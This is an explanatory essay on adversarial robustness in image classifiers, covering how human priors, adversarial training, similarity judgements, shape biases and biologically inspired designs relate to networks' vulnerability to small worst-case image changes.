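Ilyas and colleagues correctly conclude that brittleness is a property of the dataset as well as of the training method. But the first step in making their dataset was to train a network adversarially against Δ, a perturbation set that people had chosen. A new network trained on the resulting pictures picks up part of that choice, even though its own training doesn't use Δ. The experiment is therefore consistent with the broad claim, and it shows how easily a human preference can reach a network unnoticed. Ordinary image collections may contain similar preferences. An artist who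 draws a cat reproduces what people see and leaves out most of the fine patterns, and common image formats discard detail that people barely notice. In both cases, people shaped the data for reasons other than making a classifier robust.

### Texture, shape and pictures without labels

Larger and more varied datasets might make such methods unnecessary. In 2018, Robert Geirhos and colleagues introduced an early test of how networks differ from people, using pictures that combine the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a cat with an elephant's skin. A network's shape bias is the share of these pictures that it classifies by shape rather than texture. People score about 96%, while the usual ImageNet networks of the time relied mostly on texture. Geirhos and colleagues also made a version of ImageNet without the texture information, where people had again decided what to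 remove. Networks trained on this version were more robust to some kinds of image damage.

Training on unlabelled pictures can have a similar effect without anyone removing anything. Chang Ortega, Le Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative*, separated the effect of the training goal from that of the network's design. Their networks learn the joint probability of a picture x and its label y, which splits into two parts:

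log p(x, y) = log p(y | x) + log p(x).

The first part rewards correct labels, as standard training does. The second rewards the network for giving a high probability to real pictures and doesn't use labels. A single network computes both. The researchers trained 11 versions, varying a setting α from 0 (labels only) to 1 (pictures only) and keeping the design and data the same.

They compared the networks with people on six benchmarks: similarity judgements, gloss judgements, uncertainty about ambiguous pictures, errors on distorted pictures, shape bias, and the parts of a picture that matter for recognising it. An intermediate α always matched people best, at about 0.3 for the important parts of a picture, about 0.8 for uncertainty and mostly 0.5 to 0.6 for the rest. The gloss result corrects an earlier comparison, in which a generative network had matched people better than a classifier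 of a different design. When the design was held fixed, pure classification matched people's gloss judgements better than pure generation did, and a mixture of the two matched them best.

Shape bias rose steadily with α, to about 70% for the best mixtures. Chang Ortega and colleagues suggest that a classifier can reduce its loss by relying on local texture, while a network that models whole pictures has to represent how their parts fit together. But they also cite a 2026 result by Max Wolff and others that blurring an ordinary classifier's inputs reproduces part of the advantage of generative models, so some of the benefit may come from ignoring fine detail.

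This is evidence against the broad claim. A training term that used no labels moved the networks towards shape, although nobody had marked the outlines of objects or specified that texture matters less. But people chose that term, and they found the best α by comparing the networks with people. The evidence also concerns shape, not small worst-case changes, which none of the six benchmarks tested. A network can respond to an animal's outline and still change its answer when an attacker alters every pixel slightly.

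Seventy per cent is still well below people's 96%, and people and networks can favour different features even when they learn from the same few examples. Qiu and Leong (2026), in *Feature, Alignment, and Supervision in Category Learning*, taught 24 children aged five to seven some invented categories, such as "modis", that depended on an object's size, shape or pattern. They trained a network, a ResNet-18, on the same pairs of pictures. When the pairs were easy to compare and only one of the six had labels, the results were almost opposite:

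| Category depends on | Children correct | Network correct |
|---|---|---|
| Size | 69% | 91% |
| Shape | 100% | 53% |
| Pattern | 100% | 68% |

Size was the hardest category for the children and the easiest for the network, although both were given the same examples. The children's preference for shape and pattern over size must therefore have come from somewhere other than those few examples. But the children had already spent at least five years looking at and handling objects, so the experiment can't show whether the preference was innate or came from that experience, which is also a kind of data.

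### Where newer models stand

More varied training can bring a network's overall scores close to human scores while its errors remain different from human errors. Caglar, Mediano and Lin (2026), in *Directional Confusions Reveal Divergent Inductive Biases Through Rate-Distortion Geometry*, used 16 categories and 12 kinds of image distortion to study errors that go mainly one way, such as mistaking cats for dogs more often than dogs for cats. People had small imbalances in 71% of category pairs. The networks had imbalances in 54% of pairs, but these were more than three times as large, and the networks' wrong answers tended to fall into a few categories.

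Training on distorted pictures brought the overall imbalance into the human range, but imbalances still appeared in only 50% to 58% of pairs, fewer than in people. That comparison is not quite fair, because these networks were more accurate than people, and making fewer errors leaves fewer chances for imbalance. Caglar and colleagues tested 15 modern networks, including transformers and networks trained largely without labels, and every family had a larger overall imbalance than people.

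The largest current models learn from text and images together. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, gave 18 of them 544 questions that people find easy, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The best model, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, answered 97.8% correctly on a single try. People were given about a quarter of the questions and answered 90.8% of those correctly.

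The errors that remain are mostly visual. Across all 18 models, an AI judge attributed about 73% of wrong answers to misperceiving a picture, and a second judge attributed 72%. The most common problems were misjudging a position, direction or path (31% of wrong answers) and miscounting objects (23%). People were most accurate on visual questions and least accurate on mathematical and symbolic ones, while the opposite was true of models. More reasoning didn't help much with vision. When Kelly and colleagues cut the reasoning effort of Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, its reliability fell by 42.4 percentage points on mathematical and symbolic questions but only 3.1 points on visual ones. *HumanSightBench* (2026), a set of 2,876 visual questions that are easy for people, also found consistent weaknesses in models.

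The 73% figure partly reflects how the researchers chose the questions. At least one earlier model had failed each question, and 58% included a picture. The gap is also closing quickly. GPT-6 Astra got all 16 tries right on 73.9% of the groups of related visual questions, while its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, did so on 90.2%. Miscounting mugs is also a different failure from relying on a brittle feature. These benchmarks show that the newest models' vision still differs from people's in some ways, but they don't test robustness to small adversarial changes.

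### The set of pictures a network calls a cat

Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, looked beyond natural photographs to everything that a network would confidently call a cat. They define a network's perceptual manifold for a class c as

all x in [0, 1]^D with p(c | x) > 0.9,

where D is the number of values in a picture and p(c | x) is the probability that the network gives to the class. To collect examples, they start from random static and change it in small steps that raise the probability of "cat", keeping every value between 0 and 1. They stop as soon as the probability passes 0.9.

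They then estimate how many directions the examples spread out in. If λ₁, λ₂ and so on are the variances along the examples' main directions, the participation ratio is

(λ₁ + λ₂ + …)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + …).

The result is exactly 10 if ten directions have equal variance and the others have none, and it is close to 1 if one direction accounts for almost all the variance.

The participation ratio was about 3,060 out of a possible 3,072 for a standard CIFAR-10 network with 94.78% accuracy and no robust accuracy, and about 10 for natural photographs of a single class. A second measure, based on the distances between neighbouring examples, gave at least 500 for the network and about 20 for the photographs. The difference was larger on ImageNet, where a standard ResNet-50 had a value of over 130,000 out of 150,528 and photographs had a value of about 20.

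Salvatore and colleagues propose that adversarial examples exist because a network's set of "cats" spreads out in nearly every direction, so some "cat" lies close to every picture, including every picture of a dog. In their simplified model, the set is an ellipsoid. As its number of dimensions grows to 3,072, the average squared distance from a random picture to the ellipsoid falls from about 500 to about 50. The average squared distance between two random pictures is about 512.

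Larger and richer data did not remove the effect. The 2021 network CLIP learned from a very large collection of captioned images rather than from a fixed list of classes, and it scores how well a picture matches any text. For pictures of CIFAR-10's size and the text "a photo of a cat", the participation ratio was 2,650. For full-size pictures and texts such as "a photo of a bedroom", it was over 135,000, compared with about 20 for real photographs. A string of random letters gave practically the same result as the meaningful texts, and all the examples looked like static to people.

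The CLIP result is limited, however, by its high threshold for a match, which was a score of at least 0.6. Natural photographs typically score only about 0.3 on simple descriptions, and static scores about 0.25, so a typical cat photograph falls outside CLIP's "cat" set. The experiment shows that an optimiser can find static that scores far higher against a text than real photographs do, but it doesn't measure what CLIP normally recognises as a cat.

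Salvatore and colleagues also compared 18 CIFAR-10 networks and found that the more robust ones had lower participation ratios, though the most robust still had a ratio of about 250. In a network with 43.21% robust accuracy, the ratios for different classes ranged from 1,397 to 3,016, and none of the examples were recognisable. In a network with 71.07% robust accuracy, people could recognise examples from the three classes with the lowest ratios, which were horse (140), dog (133) and deer (80). The robust networks came from a public leaderboard for defences against small pixel changes, where adversarial training is the dominant method, so people had usually supplied Δ before the set shrank.

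Part of this trend may come from the 90% threshold. Robust networks usually give the correct class a probability of only 60% to 70% on test pictures they classify correctly, while standard networks often give it at least 95%. The threshold is therefore much stricter for a robust network and could make its set look smaller.

Salvatore and colleagues argue that brittle features alone can't explain the trend, because robust networks shrink the whole set instead of just ignoring particular features. But the two accounts seem compatible, since a network that no longer responds to thousands of faint patterns will also confidently assign a class to far fewer kinds of static.

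### Are photographs a fair sample of what people accept?

The comparison with people uses natural photographs to represent everything a person would call a cat. But a person would still call a photograph a cat after faint noise was added in any direction, so each photograph sits inside a small ball of acceptable pictures with all 3,072 dimensions. Strictly speaking, the human set therefore has as many dimensions as the network's. The figures of 10 and 3,060 describe how a sample spreads out, so they depend on how the researchers collected it.

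Faint noise turns out to make little difference. Take photographs with a participation ratio of 10 and add independent noise of equal strength to all 3,072 values. If q is the noise's variance divided by the photographs' own, the new ratio is

(1 + q)² / (1/10 + (2q + q²)/3,072).

| Strength of the noise relative to the photographs' own variation | Participation ratio |
|---|---|
| None | 10 |
| One tenth | 10.2 |
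| Equal | 40 |
| Twice | 232 |
| Four times | 1,492 |

People can recognise objects through a good deal of static, at least in larger pictures. If they could still recognise a small cat when the noise was twice as strong as the picture, a sample of such pictures would have a participation ratio about as high as that of the most robust networks. The ratio is higher still, at 1,536, for a sample in which the same cat fills half of every picture and random static fills the other half. A person would call every one of those pictures a cat.

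Salvatore and colleagues also sampled pictures differently for networks and people. For networks, they started from static and stopped at the first picture the network accepted, while for people they used existing photographs. If they had used photographs for both, the standard network's "cats" would also have scored about 10, because the network classifies nearly all the photographs correctly. A fairer comparison would start from static for people too and change it until they saw a cat. The human score would then probably be well above 10, though nobody knows by how much.

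That makes 10 or 20 a doubtful target for a robust network. But the trend across the 18 networks doesn't depend on the photographs, since all the networks went through the same procedure. The most direct evidence of a difference from human vision doesn't depend on the photographs either. A standard network classifies a picture as a cat with over 90% confidence when a person sees only static. Most examples from even the most robust networks still look like noise to people.

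## How can human invariances be put into training, and how well does that work?

Adversarial training is the most dependable method so far. Researchers specify the changes that people consider irrelevant and train the network against the worst of them. This makes networks much more robust and somewhat more human-like, but it lowers accuracy and takes far more computing. Other methods give a network human judgements about which objects are alike, an early preference for shapes, or a design inspired by biological vision. They can make a network more human-like in some respects, but there is little evidence that they protect it against small worst-case changes.

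### Training against the worst change

Adversarial training minimises the average loss after the worst change in Δ to each picture. Nobody can find that change exactly for a large network, so training approximates it by projected gradient descent, a search in small steps:

1. Add a small random change to the picture.
2. Calculate the gradient, which gives the effect on the loss of a slight increase in each pixel value.
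3. Move the picture a short distance in the direction that raises the loss fastest.
4. If the total change is now over the limit, shrink it back to the limit.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 several times, then adjust the network's parameters to lower the loss on the altered picture, using the original label.

Step 4 is the "projection". If the distance limit is 3 and a step brings the change to a length of 3.4, the procedure multiplies every pixel change by 3/3.4, or about 0.88.

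*Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations* (Engstrom, Tsipras and colleagues, 2019) used seven steps of length 0.5, with a distance limit of 3. A distance of 3, spread evenly over the 150,528 colour values of an ImageNet picture, changes each value by about two levels out of 255. Each step needs a gradient calculation, and updating the parameters needs one more, so training takes roughly eight times as much computing as usual. It also tends to need a larger network. The essay *Ironing Out the Squiggles* explains that a robust classifier needs a more complicated boundary because it has to separate small balls around the pictures, rather than only the pictures themselves.

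The table gives the accuracy of their ResNet-50 networks, with and without an attack of up to 3.

| Training | Restricted ImageNet, unaltered | Restricted ImageNet, attacked | ImageNet, unaltered | ImageNet, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 98.01% | 4.74% | 76.13% | 0.13% |
| Adversarial | 92.39% | 81.91% | 57.90% | 35.16% |

Adversarial training lowered ordinary accuracy by 5.6 points on the nine broad groups of restricted ImageNet and by 18.2 points on the 1,000 classes of the full set. Fine detail probably matters more when a network has to distinguish dog breeds.

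These ImageNet figures are 2019 results against a fairly simple attack, so they are a baseline, not a current record. On CIFAR-10, the usual test now lets an attacker change every colour value by up to 8 levels. Researchers run AutoAttack, a fixed set of four strong attacks, and count the pictures the network still gets right. Salvatore and colleagues point out that the result is an upper bound on robustness, because a better attack might succeed where these fail. One of the most robust networks in their March 2026 comparison scored 71.07%.

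That is almost the same as the 70.90% that Ilyas and colleagues' network reached in 2019, but the newer test is much harder. A change of 8 levels in all 3,072 values is a distance of 1.74, while the older test allowed only 0.5. Still, the newer network fails on nearly three pictures in ten after changes that would rarely mislead a person.

Few defences besides adversarial training have lasted. *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues, 2024) lists two. In certification, training maximises a level of robustness that the designer can prove. In randomised smoothing, the network classifies many noisy copies of a picture, perhaps 1,000, and the answers are combined to give a guarantee that holds with high probability. As with adversarial training, someone has to choose the kind and size of change that either method protects against.

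### A prior on what the network represents

Researchers developed adversarial training mainly for security, but Engstrom and colleagues proposed treating it as a way to impose a prior on the features a network learns. They compared it to the convolutional layer, which applies the same small filter everywhere in a picture. Engineers introduced that design because people recognise an object wherever it appears. Adversarial training also builds in a human invariance, but through the training objective.

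To see what the prior does, they studied each network's representation R(x), the list of numbers that it computes just before its final classification. Take a photograph of a dog, x₁, and one of a bird, x₂. Then look for a change to the dog that gives it the bird's representation:

minimise, over δ, the distance between R(x₁ + δ) and R(x₂).

With a standard network, the search succeeds while barely changing the photograph, so the result still looks like the dog even though its representation is nearly the same as the bird's. With an adversarially trained network, the search produces a picture that looks roughly like the bird. This also works when the search starts from random noise, and for objects from classes not in the training data. The adversarially trained network's representation is therefore approximately invertible, meaning that someone with only the list of numbers can recover the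 main features of the picture.

Another version of the test limited how far the search could move from the dog. The standard network's representation came close to the bird's within a short distance, but the robust network's did so only when the limit was much larger than 3, the largest change used in its training. The prior about tiny changes had therefore also altered how the network treated much larger ones. The analysis of two Gaussian clouds gives one reason to expect this, because robust training there blends the data's way of measuring distance with the attacker's, which changes distances everywhere.

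The same method can add a feature to a picture. Engstrom and colleagues picked one number in the representation and changed a photograph to increase it, stopping when it exceeded all the others. With a robust network, this added recognisable things such as stripes or red limbs and left the rest of the photograph intact, whereas with a standard network it usually produced patterns that meant nothing to people. Earlier researchers had obtained better-looking pictures from standard networks by adding a preference for natural-looking images to the search, but nobody could tell how much of the result came from the network rather than from the added preference.

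This is good evidence that the features have changed, though Engstrom and colleagues judged by eye whether the pictures were recognisable.

### Changes that also alter what people see

If a robust network relies on the features that people use, then a change that fools the network should also affect people. Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023) tested this with people in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*.

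The researchers used four versions of ResNet-50, one trained normally and three trained adversarially at limits of 1, 3 and 10. They used each version to guide changes to photographs from the nine restricted ImageNet groups, at distances from 0.1 to 50. Participants recruited online saw each picture for a fifth of a second, with no distracting pattern before or after it, and then chose one of nine labels. The researchers also used pictures of plain circles and triangles to estimate how often each participant answered at random, and corrected for it.

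Changes made with the standard network had hardly any effect on people's answers, but when changes made with the network trained at a limit of 3 reached a distance of 30, about 90% of answers no longer named the original category. Gaziv and colleagues estimate that people's answers are stable under random changes up to that size. The direction of a change therefore matters for people as well as for networks, and the robust network can be used to find directions that matter for people.

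The changes could also steer people towards a chosen category. At a distance of 30, participants picked the target 60% of the time, compared with about 11% by chance. Blending in a photograph of the target within the same distance limit had no effect. The changes also worked on photographs from the internet (55%) and on random noise (70%), although many of the pictures made from noise did not look convincing.

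Gaziv and colleagues call these short routes from one category to another "wormholes". Wormholes show that people's category judgements are easier to change than many researchers had assumed, but not that invisible changes fool people. A distance of 30 is ten times the limit used in training. Spread evenly across the picture, it changes each colour value by about 20 levels, and a targeted change is likely to be larger in some places. The altered picture often does look like the new animal.

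*Ironing Out the Squiggles* describes how Aleksander Mądry and colleagues adversarially trained a classifier of handwritten digits and then attacked it. The classifier held up well until the distance between the altered and original images reached about 4. By then the attack was erasing part of the loop of a 9 to make a 7 or a 4, or removing the middle left of an 8 to make a 3. A person might well read the altered digits the same way the classifier did.

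A successful human prior should have this effect, because the attack can't rely on a pattern that only the network uses and has to change something that people use too. But the match with people was incomplete. Nobody can calculate gradients for a human brain, so Gaziv and colleagues compared people with a second network that had the same training but a different random start. People typically needed about twice as large a change for the same disruption. Networks adversarially trained at a limit of 3 were more human-like than those trained at 1, but a limit of 10 brought no clear further gain.

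In a comment on *Ironing Out the Squiggles*, Wei Dai argued that adversarial training may only treat symptoms, by making a network give less weight to certain features. The results on inversion and on human perception count against the strongest version of this view, because the effects reach well beyond the changes used in training. Other results support a weaker version, since adversarially trained networks are closer to human vision but still differ from it. Most of the pictures that Salvatore and colleagues made with even the most robust networks still looked like noise, and Reznik and colleagues found that robust networks disagree with people about pictures on which people largely agree.

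### Learning from human similarity judgements

People can also give a network information about what they see without listing any changes. *Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels* (Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues, 2025) used people's judgments of which of three pictures is the odd one out to teach a network how people group things. For example, a standard network may place a lizard near plants and fruit of a similar colour or texture, while people group it with other animals.

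Existing human answers covered only 1,854 objects, one picture each, so the researchers used them to train a "teacher" that could answer for many more pictures. They started with SigLIP, a network trained on pictures and text. It turns each picture into a list of numbers, and the similarity of two pictures is the sum of the products of their matching numbers. The researchers adjusted these lists with a single linear transformation,

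x′ = Wx + b,

where x is the original list, and W and b are a matrix and a vector that they fitted to the human answers. In a set of three pictures, the teacher's probability that i and j belong together and k is the odd one out is

exp(Sᵢⱼ) / [exp(Sᵢⱼ) + exp(Sᵢₖ) + exp(Sⱼₖ)],

where S is the similarity. If a dog and a wolf have a similarity of 2 and each has a similarity of 0 to a chair, the chair is the odd one out with probability 79%. If people seem 90% certain, fitting moves the teacher's 79% towards 90%. It therefore learns how certain people are as well as which answer they give. A penalty keeps the transformation simple, so that it preserves what SigLIP already knew about closely related pictures.

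The researchers then used the teacher to sort ImageNet pictures into clusters and to answer the question for new sets of three pictures, two from one cluster and one from another. The resulting dataset is called AligNet. They trained other networks on it to match the teacher's probabilities, with a penalty for moving too far from the networks' original parameters.

An ordinary ImageNet classifier agreed with people 34.9% of the time on the original human data, barely above the 33.3% expected by chance. After training on AligNet, it agreed 60.5% of the time. Because people disagree with each other, no network could exceed about 66.7%. On new questions about very different kinds of objects, the trained networks matched the majority answer 66% to 69% of the time, compared with 61.9% for a typical person.

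About half of this gain came from copying a stronger network rather than from human judgements. In a supplement to the preprint, Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2024) repeated the procedure with a teacher that had not learned from any human answers, and the ordinary classifier still improved to 47.5%. For classifying pictures from a single labelled example per class, most of the benefit came from the copying, and the human judgements added a smaller but consistent improvement.

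The training also raised accuracy for every network in the main comparison on ImageNet-A, a set of unaltered photographs that networks tend to misclassify, by up to 9.5 percentage points. Average gains were only 1.8 points on blurred, noisy or otherwise damaged pictures and 1.4 points on drawings, sculptures and similar renditions. The SigLIP networks became slightly worse on both.

None of these tests involves searching for the worst small change to a picture. Adversarial training is the method that works best against such changes, but success on one kind of difficult picture doesn't guarantee success on another. In a survey that the supplement cites, adversarial training raised a network's accuracy on renditions from 32.8% to 50.7% but lowered its accuracy on ImageNet-A, a set of difficult natural photographs, from 11.3% to 8.8%.

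There is also little reason to expect odd-one-out answers to make a network robust to tiny changes. They show that people find a lizard more like a dog than like a fern, but not whether two pictures of the same lizard that differ by two levels per pixel should get the same label. Muttenthaler and colleagues also tested whether their networks matched people's judgements of how similar small, distorted patches of pictures look. Training on AligNet changed these scores by less than two percentage points, sometimes for the worse. The training mainly reorganised the networks' concepts and had little effect on how they respond to fine detail.

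### Starting with shapes and surfaces

Another approach controls what a network learns first. In *Perceptual Inductive Bias Is What You Need Before Contrastive Learning*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025) took the idea from David Marr, who argued that human vision works out boundaries and surfaces before it recognises objects. Ordinary contrastive learning, which trains a network to match altered copies of the same picture, has no such early stage, so the network can rely on texture from the start.

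Li and colleagues used a separate program to find the main object in each picture and reduce it to a silhouette. Their network turned the silhouettes into lists of numbers and grouped similar ones into clusters. Training then moved the representation of each full picture towards the centre of its silhouette's cluster. A network trained this way might give a round clock and a plate similar representations, whatever their colours. In other versions, the network learned to match a picture to an image of its surface colours or of its shading.

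The silhouettes helped the network early in training but hindered it later. The table shows accuracy on a 100-class subset of ImageNet after 100 or 400 passes through the training data. MoCoV2 is a standard contrastive learning method.

| Training | After 100 passes | After 400 passes |
|---|---|---|
| MoCoV2 | 61.7% | 77.0% |
| Silhouettes | 70.2% | 71.8% |
| Silhouettes for 100 passes, then MoCoV2 | 70.2% | 78.0% |

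Shape is useful at first, but many different objects have similar outlines, so if a network keeps grouping images by outline, its groups match the true classes less and less. Combining the two stages solves this, although the final gain over MoCoV2 is only one point.

The silhouette network was the only one in the comparison to classify more by shape than by texture when the two conflicted. It was also more accurate on average than the standard methods across 17 sets of unusual or distorted pictures. But training on silhouettes throughout gave much lower final accuracy than the two-stage method, so the most shape-biased network was not the most accurate. The experiments used a small network, and Li and colleagues didn't test adversarial attacks.

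As with AligNet, people supplied the preference without mentioning Δ. They decided that an object's outline matters and chose a program to extract it. This is a human prior, and it makes networks measurably more human-like, but it is unknown whether it makes them harder to attack.

### A design inspired by biological vision

*Ensemble everything everywhere* (Fort and Lakshminarayanan, 2024) reported that a biologically inspired design made a network much more robust to worst-case changes without adversarial training. The design gives the network several noisy copies of a picture at different resolutions and trains a separate classifier on each of several layers, instead of only the last. It then combines the classifiers' answers using a rule called CrossMax, which stops any one layer from dominating.

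Suppose three layers give "cat" scores of 5, 4 and 4 and "dog" scores of 2, 3 and 20, because an attack has fooled the third layer. Averaging would give 4.3 for cat and 8.3 for dog. CrossMax first subtracts each layer's highest score from both of its scores, which leaves 0, 0 and −16 for cat and −3, −1 and 0 for dog. It then subtracts each class's highest remaining score, which changes nothing here because both are 0. Finally it takes, say, the second-highest score for each class. That gives 0 for cat and −1 for dog, so the answer is "cat".

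Fort and Lakshminarayanan claimed a robust accuracy of about 72% on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 classes, for changes of up to 8 levels. Attacks on the network also tended to produce recognisable pictures. For example, an attack starting from a blank image with "cat" as the target produced an image with a cat's features. Fort and Lakshminarayanan proposed an "Interpretability-Robustness Hypothesis" that a model will be robust if the attacks on it typically look meaningful to people.

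The independent evaluation by Zhang and colleagues found far less robustness. They suspected gradient masking, in which a defence makes adversarial examples hard for a gradient search to find without removing them. The search moves uphill on the loss, so it gets stuck if the loss surface is covered in small spikes. The random noise in this design produced such spikes, and CrossMax made them worse.

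To check the original attack, they altered the end of the network so that every picture had an adversarial example nearby. The attack should have found one every time, but it did so for only 60% of the pictures. They then built a stronger attack from known techniques. The table shows accuracy as they added each technique.

| Attack | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | 64.1% |
| AutoAttack, as in the original tests | 61.8% | 47.9% |
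| Gradient search with 500 steps | 54.0% | 34.6% |
| Search on a copy that uses averaging instead of CrossMax | 32.6% | 22.2% |
| Average each gradient over many random versions of the input | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| More steps, more averaging and a different loss | 11.3% | 13.8% |

Combining this attack with a second one brought the figures down to 10.9% and 13.6%. Each figure comes from only 100 test pictures, but the fall of about 50 points on CIFAR-10 is too large to be explained by the small sample. Zhang and colleagues trained their networks with the released code because the larger models behind the highest claims were not public. Fort found a bug in an earlier version of their report that allowed changes larger than the limit, and the figures here are corrected.

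The design is probably still more robust than a standard network, which usually scores about zero on this test. But attacks on it look meaningful to people even though its robustness is low, which makes it a clear counterexample to the hypothesis. Zhang and colleagues point to an earlier defence, ME-Net, with the same two properties.

A related design, VOneNet, puts a simulation of the brain's first visual area in front of an ordinary network. Its designers reported in 2020 that this improved robustness. *Alignment and Adversarial Robustness* (Hoak, Li and McDaniel, 2025) tried to include seven networks of this type in a large comparison, but AutoAttack couldn't run on them because the design altered or masked their gradients. Hoak and colleagues suspect the earlier results overstated the robustness, though they didn't measure by how much.

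### Do human-likeness and robustness go together?

Hoak and colleagues looked for a general connection between 118 networks' scores on 106 benchmarks and their robustness to adversarial attack. Some of the benchmarks compare networks with recordings from primate brains, some compare them with human behaviour, and others measure performance on tasks such as classifying distorted pictures. To test robustness, the researchers ran AutoAttack on ImageNet pictures with changes of up to 0.25, 0.5 or 1 level per colour value. These limits are very small, but larger ones would have reduced many networks' accuracy to zero and left nothing to compare.

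On average, the connection was weak. Similarity to brain recordings explained at most 13% of the differences in robust accuracy between networks. Similarity to human behaviour explained 7.1% at the smallest limit and had no statistically significant connection at the others. At the two larger limits, networks that scored higher on many of the individual behavioural benchmarks tended to be less robust.

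Some benchmarks were much better predictors, including several that measure whether a network classifies by shape or by texture and two that compare its responses to textures with those of early visual areas. This fits the idea that reliance on fine local patterns makes networks brittle. It doesn't show that teaching a network to prefer shape would make it robust, because the networks differed in many other ways. For instance, adversarial training could produce both a preference for shape and robustness, and a few adversarially trained networks among the 118 could account for much of the correlation.

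Making a network robust by adversarial training also tends to make its features more recognisable and its mistakes more like human ones. The evidence for the reverse is weaker, because other methods of making networks more human-like haven't reliably made them robust, and most researchers who tried such methods didn't run the attacks needed to test robustness.

This difference arises partly because robustness requires the right answer for every change in Δ, including very rare ones that only a deliberate search would find, while most measures of human-likeness are averages over a sample of pictures. A network could agree with people on every picture in a sample of a million and still give a different answer on a slightly altered version of each one. A human prior that concerns only typical pictures doesn't constrain the network's answers on those altered versions. Adversarial training does,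 but only as far as the designer's choice of Δ matches the changes that people ignore.

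## Why is it hard to state which changes should not matter?

Nobody has a formula for the changes people ignore, so researchers use simple limits on how much pixel values can change. These limits exclude many changes that don't affect what people see in a picture, such as a slight rotation or a little fog, and allow some that turn one object into another. Adversarial training passes both mistakes on to the network.

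### Changes that the set leaves out

Hardly anyone would notice if a photograph were shifted one pixel to the left. But where a black area meets a white one, the shift changes a pixel by the full 255 levels, while the usual limit in robustness tests on CIFAR-10 is 8 levels per pixel.

Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi (2020), in *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness*, tested how far robustness to one kind of change protects against others. They trained networks on 100 ImageNet classes, most of the networks against a single kind of change, and attacked each network with five kinds. They limited the attacks so that people would find the five kinds of change about equally noticeable. The last column of the table gives the share of pictures a network got right under all five attacks. The other columns leave out the attack that changes the picture's JPEG-compressed form.

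| Trained against | Unaltered | Limit on each pixel | Limit on total distance | Warping | Recolouring | All five |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 89.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 2.4% | 0.0% |
| Limit on each pixel | 81.7% | 55.7% | 3.7% | 4.6% | 37.5% | 0.5% |
| Limit on total distance | 75.3% | 46.1% | 41.0% | 22.8% | 31.2% | 12.3% |
| Warping | 77.1% | 2.6% | 1.2% | 65.3% | 2.9% | 0.6% |
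| Recolouring | 90.1% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 69.3% | 0.0% |

Protection sometimes carried over to other attacks, but never to all of them. Training against more attacks helps only with those attacks. On CIFAR-10, Laidlaw and colleagues trained a network against whichever of four attacks did the most damage. It got 21.4% of pictures right under all four, but only 1.1% under a new kind of attack.

Some changes are obvious to people but don't mislead them. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) describes a test that laid geometric patterns over photographs from ten easily distinguished classes. Six people were right over 93% of the time at every level of difficulty, while most of the networks often got much worse even at the easy level. An adversarially fine-tuned network did much better.

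Dan Hendrycks and Justin Gilmer argued in a 2019 comment, to which Engstrom and colleagues replied, that researchers had focused too much on tiny pixel changes. They described networks trained on ImageNet photographs from which a filter had removed everything but the finest detail. The filtered pictures look plain grey to people, but the networks picked the right one of 1,000 classes for half of them. They also pointed out that adversarial training makes a network less sensitive to fine detail but more sensitive to gradual changes across a picture, such as fog. Adversarial training lowered accuracy on foggy pictures from 85.7% to 55.3%. In their view, such a network has only exchanged one set of superficial patterns for another.

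Engstrom and colleagues agree that pixel limits cover "a very small subset" of the changes that models should withstand. They add that other kinds of predictive pattern that people can't interpret would support their thesis. This is a good answer about the grey pictures, but the fog result is more of a problem for the proposed remedy, because the network got worse at something people do easily.

A pixel limit also covers only images close to natural photographs. Reznik and colleagues used an image generator to make 1,008 pictures that did not have to stay close to a photograph. Each picture led two robust networks to different answers, such as "lion" and "race car", and 60 people chose between the two. The four networks tested agreed with people 48.6% to 51.3% of the time, while the majority choice of other participants predicted a person's choice at least 85% of the time.

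An average near 50% follows from the design, because whenever two networks disagree, exactly one of them matches the person. But a network that sorted pictures as people do would have matched them more often than the networks it was compared with, and none did. Seventeen other robust networks, which were not used to make the pictures, agreed with individual participants 67.3% of the time, while participants agreed with one another 81.3% of the time. Among these 17, the networks with higher robust accuracy did not agree more closely with people.

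### Networks that ignore too much

Adversarial examples show a network responding to changes that people ignore. Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018) studied the opposite failure in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*. In excessive invariance, a picture changes enough that people would give a different answer, but the network's answer stays the same.

Jacobsen and colleagues built an image classifier that can run backwards, so its full output determines the picture exactly. For ImageNet, 1,000 of the output numbers are class scores, and the rest don't affect the classification. They combined the class scores of one picture with the remaining numbers of another and ran the network backwards. The result looked like the second picture, but the network gave it exactly the same probabilities for all 1,000 classes as the first. A gradient search produced pictures of the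 same kind for an ordinary ResNet-152.

They trace this partly to the standard loss. Once the class scores predict the labels well, the loss does not push the network to use other features that distinguish the classes. They added one pixel to each handwritten digit in a training set, at a position that indicated its class. A ResNet made no errors on these digits, but it misclassified 73.8% once the pixel was removed. They then added a loss term that penalised their reversible network for leaving class information in the outputs it did not use for classification. This cut its error on the same test from 57.1% to 34.7%.

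So the labels don't specify which changes should or shouldn't matter. Adversarial training can make excessive invariance worse, because it rewards the network for giving the same answer throughout the perturbation set Δ.

### An 8 that is closer to a 9

Δ can include the wrong pictures, as a small example with digits shows. Each digit is drawn on a grid of 15 pixels, where 1 is full ink and 0 is blank paper.

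```
  8         9       pale 8

■ ■ ■     ■ ■ ■     ▒ ▒ ▒
■ · ■     ■ · ■     ▒ · ▒
■ ■ ■     ■ ■ ■     ▒ ▒ ▒
■ · ■     · · ■     ▒ · ▒
■ ■ ■     ■ ■ ■     ▒ ▒ ▒
```

The 8 and the 9 differ in one pixel, so the distance between them is 1. The pale 8 has half the ink in each of its 13 inked pixels, so its distance from the full 8 is √(13 × 0.5²) ≈ 1.8. By this measure, the 8 is closer to the 9 than to a paler copy of itself.

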